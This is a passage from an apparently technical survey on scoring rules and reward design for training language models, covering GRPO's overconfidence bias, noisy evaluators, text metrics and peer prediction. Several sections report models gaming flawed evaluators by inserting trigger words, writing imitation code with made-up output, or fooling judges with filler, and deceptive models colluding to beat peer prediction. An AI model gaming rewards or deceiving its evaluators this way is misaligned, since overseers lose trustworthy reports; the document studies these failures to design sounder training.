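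where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division keeps updates at a similar size whether a question's rewards are far apart or close together.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that this division makes forecasts overconfident. Suppose an event has probability p, and the algorithm scores all the reports in a group against the same outcome. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities when it does not. The true advantage of reporting q is

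p · (S(q, 1) − μ₁) + (1 − p) · (S(q, 0) − μ₀).

Subtracting the group mean without dividing gives this quantity on average, multiplied by (G − 1)/G, so it preserves the incentive. With the division, the average for a large group is approximately

p · (S(q, 1) − μ₁) / (σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p) · (S(q, 0) − μ₀) / (σ₀ + ε).

This is the double-counting of rainy days in another form. The weights are now 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀, and they change as the model changes. Ignoring ε, training favors the report that would be best if the event had probability

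(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

Ye and colleagues prove a version of this formula for any number of possible outcomes.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a model's reports cluster tightly around 0.7. Under the log score, a small difference between reports changes the reward by about 1/0.7 times the difference if the event happens and about 1/0.3 times the difference if it does not. The rewards are therefore 2.3 times as spread out when the event does not happen as when it does. Dividing the rewards by their spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence 2.3 times as much as the reward for being confidently right, which moves the target of training to a report of about 0.84. Once the reports reach 0.84, the target moves to about 0.93. In this approximation, the odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current report, so the target keeps rising until the reports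 reach certainty.

Switching to another proper score doesn't remove the bias. The slope condition that makes honesty optimal also fixes the ratio of the rewards' spreads under the two outcomes when the reports are tightly clustered, so every smooth, strictly proper score then produces the same target. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in simulations with the Brier score. The bias is small early in training if the reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the rewards then vary equally under both outcomes. It grows as the model settles on an answer.

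The effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation is easiest to see in a group of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the difference between the rewards then remains, so the better report gets +1 and the other −1, however close they were. If the true probability is 0.7 and the two reports are 0.7 and 0.9, the exaggerated report gets +1 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so training favors it over the accurate one.

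### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own randomly chosen probability of a "yes". A minimal model only had to choose a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category, and its reward was the log score. They compared GRPO with three algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. The first was GRPO without that division. The second, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group. The third, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), subtracts a prediction of the reward made by a separately trained model.

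They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the results of real experiments that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of individual genes in human cells. The model had to state the probability that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

| Algorithm | Artificial data: ECE | Artificial data: AUROC | CRISPR: ECE | CRISPR: AUROC |
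|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, standard GRPO ended up predicting 0.99 for every category with a probability above one half and 0.01 for every category with a probability below it. These predictions favored the correct outcome 75% of the time, so their 99% confidence was 24 percentage points too high, which accounts for the whole calibration error. All four algorithms had the same accuracy on this test and nearly the same on the CRISPR data (67% or 68%), so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

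The CRISPR comparison makes GRPO look worse than it might in practice, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late stage of training as the other algorithms to see where it would settle. GRPO's reward on validation data had started to fall early in training, and a developer watching that reward would probably have stopped then.

They also tested the clipping that PPO introduced and GRPO shares, which limits how much a batch of outputs can change the model when training reuses the batch for several updates. This is separate from clipping a reward. On the artificial data, they made ten updates per batch and tried both a common limit of 0.2 and a much stricter one of 0.001. Under either limit, GRPO without the division had an ECE of 0.005 and standard GRPO stayed at 0.239, so clipping the update did no harm comparable to that of the division.

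Ye and colleagues replicated the result in 2026 on a much larger model and a more realistic task. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, to search dated news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket, some with more than two possible outcomes. They used the Brier score and the log score as rewards, each with and without the division. With either reward, the division steadily worsened forecasts on held-out events by both measures, though the model's most likely outcome was right about as often. Most of the damage was to calibration. The division made forecasts too extreme in these runs, although with more than two outcomes it could in theory flatten them or shift probability between outcomes instead.

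### Removing the division

The simplest fix is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This also helps with rewards that are not scoring rules. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) studies models that may decline to answer. The prompt states a target accuracy t, and the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. But if half the outputs in a group are right and half are wrong, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns their rewards into +1 and −1 at either target, so the larger penalty has no effect.

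Most groups in the training runs contained only one or two distinct rewards, which helps explain why models in an earlier study ignored the target. With the division removed and the rewards rescaled, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

Without division by the group's standard deviation, large penalties can dominate the updates and make training unstable, so He and colleagues rescale the rewards. They multiply all the rewards for a given target by (1 − t) raised to a power that rises from 0 to 1 during training. This multiplier depends on neither the model's output nor whether it is right, so the best decision on each question stays the same. Dividing by the standard deviation can change that decision because the standard deviation depends on the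 outcome.

Papers from 2026 differ on whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the mean and then multiplies by a fixed factor of 6 instead of dividing, which improved rewards faster in a test run. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), which trains models to estimate their confidence, still defines GRPO with the division. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) derives a similar bias for image generators.

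If the right answer is known and the model outputs its probabilities directly, designers can avoid the issue by using supervised training instead of reinforcement learning to maximize the score. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) takes this approach, which has the same optimum as a suitable reinforcement learning reward but avoids the noise of sampling. It is harder to apply when the model writes its confidence as text after a long chain of reasoning.

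### Skill scores

Long before GRPO, meteorologists used skill scores, which also divide by a quantity that depends on the outcome. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's squared error to the reference forecast's.

Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the reference forecast is always 0.2. Its squared error is 0.64 on a rainy day and 0.04 on a dry one. If the employer computes a skill score for each day, the forecaster's squared error counts 16 times as much on a dry day as on a rainy one. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.5 then does best by reporting 1/17, or about 0.06.

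Averaging the errors over many days before dividing greatly reduces the problem. According to Jolliffe and Stephenson, the Brier skill score is proper if the reference's average error is a constant computed from separate data, but improper if the reference is the frequency of rain on the days being scored, because the divisor then depends on the outcomes. As the number of days grows, the divisor approaches a constant and the incentive to misreport fades. Murphy (1973), in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts*, found that a skill score computed over a whole collection of at least 100 forecasts is approximately strictly proper.

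Subtracting the reference's score is always safe if the forecaster can't influence the reference, because the subtracted amount then depends only on the outcome. Ye and colleagues compare their model with a crowd of human forecasters by subtracting the crowd's log score from the model's.

Skill scores appeal partly because zero seems to mean "no skill". Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score for yes-or-no events can fully guarantee this if it is an average of separate scores for each forecast. They call a score equitable if every forecaster who always gives the same probability has the same expected score. If it rains on a fraction π of days, an equitable score's slope on dry days divided by its slope on rainy days must be −π/(1 − π) at every report. For a proper score, this ratio must be −p/(1 − p), which changes with the report p, so a score can't meet both conditions.

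### Terms added to the reward

Training rewards often include extra terms, and any term that depends on the stated probability q can change the best report. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.1 × (q − 0.5)² from the Brier score to discourage extreme forecasts. A forecaster with a belief of 0.9 then does best by reporting about 0.86. A bonus for decisive forecasts would instead push reports away from 0.5.

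A common regularization term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behavior. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting policy. If we consider only the stated number, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each report by e^(expected score/β). Suppose the starting model is 100 times as likely to write "100%" as "70%", and the right figure is 70%. Under the Brier score, reporting 70% has an expected advantage of 0.09 over reporting 100%. At β = 0.05, this multiplies the relative probability of "70%" by only about 6, so the trained model is still more likely to write "100%". At β = 0.001, the value that Bereket and Leskovec used in the CRISPR experiment, the starting preference has a negligible effect.

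Penalties for badly formatted answers are safer. Ye and colleagues show that such a penalty leaves the best forecasts unchanged if an optimal forecaster can satisfy every formatting rule, although it can still affect training updates. The designer must also decide how to score a forecast that the program can't read. Under the Brier score, a reward of 0 for unreadable output would be higher than the −0.21 expected by an honest forecaster with a belief of 0.7. Bereket and Leskovec avoided this problem by giving unreadable outputs ln(0.01), the worst score a valid report could receive.

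## Scoring against an evaluator that makes mistakes

In training, the outcome used for scoring comes from an evaluator, which may be an answer key, a program, a person or another language model. All of these make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes and their effects. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

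### Confidence in passing

Let e₁ be the rate at which the evaluator rejects right answers and e₀ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right then passes with probability

m = p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀.

The truth affects the score only through the evaluator's verdict, so under a strictly proper rule the only best report is q = m, the probability of passing. Suppose an answer is correct with probability p = 0.6, and the evaluator fails a correct answer with probability e₁ = 0.1 and passes an incorrect one with probability e₀ = 0.2. The best report is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise describes the expected verdict as the Brier score's unique optimum in the standard training set-up.

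The difference between 0.60 and 0.62 is small because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. They cancel exactly at p = e₀/(e₀ + e₁), which is about 0.67 here. The evaluator's mistakes raise confidence when p is below that point and lower it when p is above.

| Evaluator | Best report if p = 0.1 | Best report if p = 0.6 | Best report if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (e₁ = 0.1, e₀ = 0.2) | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
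| Rule-based checker (e₁ = 0.104, e₀ = 0) | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Language model (e₁ = 0.162, e₀ = 0.336) | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

With the language model as evaluator, a well-trained model would state 39% confidence in answers that are correct 10% of the time. Testing its calibration with the same evaluator wouldn't reveal the problem, because the evaluator would mark 39% of those answers correct.

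A similar gap arises when experts disagree and a vote decides the label. Suppose 60% of doctors would call a skin lesion benign. With enough voters, the label will almost always be "benign", so a model that can predict the vote should state near certainty, even though 40% of doctors would disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) concludes that calibrating to voted labels gives consistent estimates of the wrong quantity.

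The evaluator's mistakes can also affect which answer the model should give. If the reward is correctness plus the Brier score, the expected reward is m² − (m − q)², so the best answer is the one most likely to pass. When the error rates are the same for every answer and sum to less than 1, m rises with p, so the answer most likely to pass is also the most likely to be right. Such mistakes distort the model's confidence but give it no reason to change its answer.

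### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows the error rates can convert a report back into a probability of being right, using p = (m − e₀)/(1 − e₁ − e₀). A designer can also build this conversion into the score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start from any strictly proper score S and pay

- [(1 − e₀) · S(q, 1) − e₁ · S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the answer passes
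- [(1 − e₁) · S(q, 0) − e₀ · S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if it fails

To check this, suppose the answer is right, so it passes with probability 1 − e₁ and fails with probability e₁. In the average of the two payments, the S(q, 0) terms are −(1 − e₁)e₁ and e₁(1 − e₁), which cancel. The S(q, 1) terms add up to (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀, which equals 1 − e₁ − e₀ and cancels the denominator. The average payment is therefore S(q, 1), the same as with a perfect evaluator. The same steps give S(q, 0) for a wrong answer, so the best report is again p.

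With the Brier score, a stated confidence of 0.6 and the example's error rates, the corrected score is −0.13 for a pass and −0.42 for a fail. A right answer averages 0.9 × (−0.13) + 0.1 × (−0.42), or −0.16, which is the same as its ordinary Brier score.

The correction needs error rates that sum to less than 1. If they sum to 1, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so the verdict carries no information and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is above 1, wrong answers pass more often than right ones, and the designer can swap the evaluator's verdicts. As the sum approaches 1, the corrected score becomes very noisy, because the correction multiplies the gap between the scores for passing and failing by 1/(1 − e₁ − e₀). This factor is 1.4 in the example but 5 if both rates are 0.4.

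The designer also has to know the error rates. If the designer believes that e₀ is 0.1 when it is 0.2, a model whose answer has a 0.6 chance of being right will report 0.65 under the corrected score. The uncorrected score would elicit 0.62, which is closer to 0.6.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by estimating how often the evaluator flips a reward and correcting for it. For a right-or-wrong reward, however, the formula above only scales and shifts the reward, so the best answer stays the same.

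### When the error rates depend on the answers

The proof treats e₁ and e₀ as constants, but in practice they are averages over whichever answers the designer checked. Training changes which answers the policy produces, and it can shift the policy toward wrong answers that the evaluator accepts.

Suppose the evaluator fails 10% of right answers and passes 20% of wrong ones, but also accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. Under correctness plus the Brier score, a model that is sure of a right answer does best to state a confidence of 0.9, which earns 0.81 on average. A wrong answer that contains the phrase, stated with full confidence, always earns 1. The corrected score raises the average for the right answer to 1, but it also raises the reward for the wrong one to 1.29, because it adds to the reward for every pass to make up for right answers that fail. The wrong answer's advantage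 therefore grows from 0.19 to 0.29.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends using its scores to train a separate confidence estimate while the policy stays fixed. It advises against using them alone as the policy's reward, because optimizing the policy against the score may change the distribution that must stay fixed for the guarantee to hold.

Even without deliberate cheating, an evaluator's error rates vary with the answers it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite an evaluator that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest. A correction based on the average rejection rate would leave a model underconfident on hard questions and overconfident on easy ones.

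### Training with random mistakes

In several experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers deliberately introduced mistakes to see how much they harm training. When mistakes are random, subtracting the group's average reward leaves the expected training signal multiplied by 1 − e₁ − e₀. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, predicts that learning slows down if this number is positive, stalls if it is zero, and goes backward if it is negative. Their experiments on code generation broadly agreed, but the type of mistake also mattered. When the number was 0.3, the model's final score was 16.0 if most mistakes were rejections of right answers and 14.6 if most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without mistakes.

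In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests, and evaluated it on 90 others using the real test results. In their main experiment, they flipped every test result for some groups of attempts at the same problem during training. Flipping 20% of groups lowered the final reward by less than one percentage point from a baseline of 0.890, though with only a few runs, the results are also compatible with a loss of nearly three points. Flipping 30% lowered the reward by two points, and flipping 40% lowered it substantially.

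Whole-group flips are a mild mistake. They reverse the advantage of every attempt in the group, so if they happen with probability f < 1/2, the average update keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − 2f. Flipping individual attempts can scramble the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, the best reward was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with whole-group flips, though Plesner and colleagues ran the individual version only twice.

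Tolerance for wrong rewards also depends on the model. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 test fell from 75.9% to 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of training questions were flipped, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, but got worse on graph problems when 50% were corrupted.

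*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training reinforces a wrong answer key only if the model can produce the matching answer. If it can't, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from the question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used models' own wrong answers as keys, which are easy for the models to produce. When every key was wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower. They also rechecked that the keys were wrong, since 16.4% of the wrong answers they first collected turned out to be right.

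### Training with mistakes the model can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random evaluator mistakes with ones that follow a pattern in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to add long decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the right answer. They then deliberately broke the evaluator in different ways. With a working evaluator, the models went from answering about 20% of the sums correctly to about 90%.

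When the evaluator wrongly rejected correct answers, it mostly delayed learning. In one extreme version, it rejected everything written in English, so almost no answer passed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Accepting wrong answers was far more harmful. When the evaluator accepted any output containing "Certainly", OLMo's accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for normal training. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Models trained with "Certainly" added it to the start of mostly correct working, while those trained with "python" wrote imitation code and made up its output.

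Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by averaging the true advantage of all outputs that contain a given trigger. A common trigger that tends to appear in worse-than-average outputs leads to collapse, because training reinforces the flaws in those outputs along with the trigger. A trigger that appears in better-than-average outputs leads to a plateau, because once nearly every output passes, no difference in reward is left to learn from. Rare triggers associated with bad outputs tended to disappear before they did any harm.

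The evaluator's error rate at the start of training did not predict the result well. In another experiment, the evaluator accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by step 50, and accuracy leveled off. Accepting errors on only one side of the right answer removed some of these mistakes, but the models ended up worse, perhaps because the reward now pushed them consistently toward overestimates or underestimates. Using a correct evaluator on one step in ten mostly fixed the plateaus, but "python" still caused a collapse.

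These triggers were artificial, but language models used as evaluators have real ones. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approve a response of a single colon. In one training run against a judge fooled by generic openers, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

A better judge helps. Plesner and colleagues replaced the test results in their programming task with a language model's predictions of which tests the code would pass. Without training, Qwen3-8B had a reward of 0.487.

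| Evaluator during training | Best true reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The reward from the smaller judge kept rising while the true reward fell. Both judges approved over 90% of the passing results, so they differed mainly in how often they approved failing ones. However, there was only one run per judge, and each judge scored different programs because it was training a different model.

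These experiments measured accuracy or reward, not the calibration of stated confidence, so they don't directly test the algebraic result that confidence drifts from p toward m. They do show that the evaluator's error rates can move far enough during training to undermine a correction that assumes they are fixed.

### Turning text into probabilities

Essays, reviews and summaries have no single right answer, so evaluators often compare them with a reference text. However, *MATCHA* (Li, Etoglu and colleagues) found that metrics based on shared words or on numerical representations of meaning often gave nearly identical scores to texts that contradicted each other.

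In 2024, Yifan Wu and Jason Hartline proposed a way to apply proper scoring rules to text. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains and extends it. In the paper's example, students review each other's homework, and an instructor's review is the reference. A language model first summarizes the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as "the base case is wrong". It then decides whether each review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The method treats silence as a report of the prior, which is the share of submissions for which the instructor agreed with the point. A proper scoring rule then scores the review on each point, and the method combines these scores into one for the whole review.

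Suppose the instructor finds the base case wrong in 20% of submissions. One of the rules that Wu and Hartline tested gives these scores:

| Student's review | Instructor: base case is wrong | Instructor: base case is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is wrong | 1 | 0.375 |
| Says it is fine | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework averages 0.5 whatever they write, so inventing criticism doesn't raise their score. A student who reads it carefully and always agrees with the instructor averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.70.

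Wu and Hartline prove that the method remains proper even if the language model misreads a student's opinion, as long as it reverses the opinion no more than half the time. The method also remains proper if the points are poorly chosen, though it may then reward unimportant comments. But the proof assumes that the model reads the instructor's reviews perfectly. If the model misreads them, the recorded outcome is wrong and the problem of the noisy evaluator returns.

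A proper score can still differ from people's judgments of which reviews are good. Lu and colleagues therefore search among the proper rules for the one whose scores are closest to the instructor's grades, which amounts to learning how much each point should count. On reviews from 22 assignments in two algorithms classes, their scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.29 for the best of the earlier, unfitted rules. A language model that graded the reviews directly reached 0.55, but it hadn't been fitted to the instructor's grades.

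### Testing text metrics for gaming

Correlation with human ratings shows how well a metric judges ordinary text, but not what happens when the writer tries to raise the score. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, test for both, using seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They degrade some texts, for example by deleting every other sentence, and check that the score falls. They manipulate others by rephrasing them, adding empty filler or making every claim more extreme, and check that the score doesn't rise.

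An alternative to a direct judge is to estimate mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. Editing a response without learning anything new about the task can't increase its mutual information with the reference. The most reliable version splits the reference into separate statements and asks a language model whether the response supports each one. It then repeats this with the reference for an unrelated task and subtracts the second result from the first, so that generic praise or filler doesn't raise the score.

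| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed (of 37) | Successful manipulations (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Mutual information, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Mutual information, separate statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The judges agreed most closely with people but were also the easiest to fool. Claude Haiku 4.5 was vulnerable as a judge but not when it answered the narrower questions used in the mutual-information metrics, so the metrics' robustness comes at least partly from their design. The judges also tended to reward answers that another model had rewritten from the question alone. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure, although a capable model's fresh answer may sometimes be better than the original.

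The mutual-information guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. If the estimate is within ε of the true value for every possible manipulation, no manipulation can raise the expected score by more than 2ε. Training would push a model toward the texts on which the estimate is worst, and testing a fixed list of six manipulations can't show how large ε is on those texts. Xu and colleagues leave to future work tests with an adversary that searches for such texts.

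## Rewarding reports when the truth is unavailable or rarely checked

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome to score against, and sometimes there isn't one. Nobody can look up whether a restaurant is good, and people may be unable to check an argument by a model that knows more than they do. A designer can still reward honesty by scoring reports against one another, or by checking only a few of them.

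### Scoring one report against another

When the truth is unavailable, paying people for agreeing with each other can reward false reports if one answer is more common than the other. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect the next buyer to have a good one with probability 0.54. If the next buyer reports honestly and the scheme pays for agreement, the first buyer can expect to earn more by claiming that the experience was good.

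This example comes from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which appeared in *Management Science* the following year and introduced the peer-prediction method. With two buyers, Alice and Bob, it works as follows:

1. Alice reports a good or bad experience.
2. The designer uses Bayes' rule to turn her report into a forecast of Bob's. If she says "good", the forecast gives a 0.71 chance that Bob will say "good" too. If she says "bad", it gives 0.54.
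3. Bob reports, and Alice receives the log score of that forecast. The designer scores Bob against Alice in the same way.

After a bad experience, Alice's score averages −0.69 if she reports it honestly and −0.75 if she claims it was good. After a good experience, it averages −0.60 if she is honest and −0.67 if she lies. She doesn't need to calculate any of this. An honest report leads the designer to the forecast she would have made herself, so a proper score gives her no reason to lie.

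Honesty is a best response for Alice only if Bob is honest too. The designer must also know the probabilities in the example, and Alice must agree with them.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, doesn't require the designer to know the probabilities. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores ln(x/y), where x is the share of people who gave it and y is the geometric mean of the predictions for it, so answers that are more common than predicted score high. A log score weighted by α rewards accurate predictions.

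Suppose many people buy the same bad product, and 55% of them report a bad experience. Those with a bad experience predicted that 46% would say "bad", and the others predicted 29%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is about 37.5%, so "bad" scores ln(0.55/0.375), or 0.38, while "good" scores −0.30. If the product had been good, "bad" would have scored −0.73 and "good" 0.22. A buyer with a bad experience thinks the product is 79% likely to be bad, and so expects to score 0.15 by saying "bad" and −0.19 by saying "good". The truthful answer has the higher expected score because people who hold an opinion should expect others to underestimate how common it is.

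The theory requires many respondents, who must share the same prior beliefs and state probabilities. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) write that probabilities are cumbersome to ask for and that people are notoriously bad at stating them.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Suppose that Alice and Bob always say "good", whatever they experienced. Under the mechanism of Miller and colleagues, each then scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, while honest reporting averages −0.63. Neither can gain by changing their report alone, so this is also an equilibrium. It rewards both of them more than honesty does but gives the designer no information. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof that the same problem affects every truthful mechanism with two people, one yes-or-no question and no reports other than their answers.

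Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh avoided this problem in 2013 by using several questions. Alice earns 1 if she and Bob agree about the same product, but loses 1 if her report on a second product matches his report on a third. If both are honest, they agree about the same product 62.5% of the time and about different products 54.5% of the time, so she earns 0.08 on average. If both always say "good", the bonus and the penalty cancel and she earns nothing. The penalty also removes the incentive to give the popular answer. After a bad experience, Alice expects to earn 0.11 by saying "bad" and to lose 0.11 by saying "good".

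Prelec's method has a similar safeguard. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the ratio of actual to predicted shares is 1 and the answers score zero. Honest reporting gives a higher average total score as long as α is below 1.

Rewarding only exact agreement is less suitable when there are more than two possible answers. A student who thinks an essay deserves 4 out of 5 may also think a classmate is more likely than usual to give it a 5. Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement mechanism therefore rewards any pair of reports that tend to occur together. The designer needs to know only which pairs do so, and can estimate this from reports on many tasks. No strategy then earns more than honesty, and reporting without looking at the essay earns strictly less, but some misreports may earn the same. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck developed a more general approach that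 rewards each person according to the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, so discarding information lowers the reward. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) builds on this approach.

### Reporters that share their errors

These mechanisms reward whatever the reporters have in common, which may not be the truth. Miller and colleagues assume that, once the product's quality is known, one buyer's experience gives no further information about another's. Language models trained on similar text are likely to violate this assumption, because they may share misconceptions and react to the same superficial features of a question.

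Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, their average reward is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Now suppose both say "yes" whenever the question has an even number of words. If half the questions do, the models always agree on the same question and agree half the time on different ones, so their average reward is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't prevent this, because their reports still vary with the question. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention a proposal to address it by checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth.

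### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, apply peer prediction to free-form answers. Several participant models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. Participant s earns

log P(answer of t | answer of s) − log P(answer of t)

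for each participant t, where P is the expert's probability. An answer therefore scores well if reading it helps the expert predict the other answers. If everyone gave the same stock answer and the expert expected it, reading one copy wouldn't help to predict another and the score would be zero.

If all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when these beliefs differ, provided there are enough participants and experts. Even at a loose tolerance, their formula requires about 70 of each for a four-option question and about 80,000 of each for free text of up to 1,000 characters. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The experiments used only a few participants and usually one expert, so the theorem can't explain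 their results.

The training experiment started with a Llama-3.1-8B model after fine-tuning on 50,000 deceptive answers had lowered its accuracy. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered 37,079 questions, and an expert with only 135 million parameters scored their answers. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, without any answer key, recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters. However, the training used a fixed set of 120,000 pairs, which gave the model little opportunity to search for answers that exploit the expert.

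Qiu and colleagues also used the score to compare Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The larger models generally scored higher. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Surprisingly, the method resisted deception best when the expert was much weaker than the participants, including at size ratios above 100. Models used as ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so depends heavily on the answer it has just read, which makes a misleading one more damaging. A similar pattern appeared when they tested how well scores predicted whether individual answers were correct:

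| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

*Correlation between an answer's score and its correctness, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.*

Anyone with a trustworthy judge of about the participants' size would do better to use it directly.

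The theorems cover deviation from honesty by a single model but not collusion by a group. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. The method worked better with a 360-million-parameter expert, although results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The method may also fail if honest models share a mistake, since their answers would still help to predict one another.

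### Checking a few reports

If the score is the only reward, a designer can check and score a random tenth of the reports and give the rest a reward of zero. This multiplies every expected score by 0.1 and leaves the best report unchanged, as long as the chance of a check doesn't depend on the report. The problem is harder when the reporter also benefits directly from a high report. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers students who grade their own home exams and want high grades. The teacher can call some of them in for a supervised test.

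Suppose first that this test reveals a student's true score exactly. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and the lowest grade the teacher may give is −ξ. The teacher chooses a cutoff γ and announces two rules:

- A student who reports γ or less receives γ and is never tested.
- A student who reports r above γ receives r, but faces a test with probability (r − γ)/(r + ξ). Anyone the test exposes as a liar receives −ξ.

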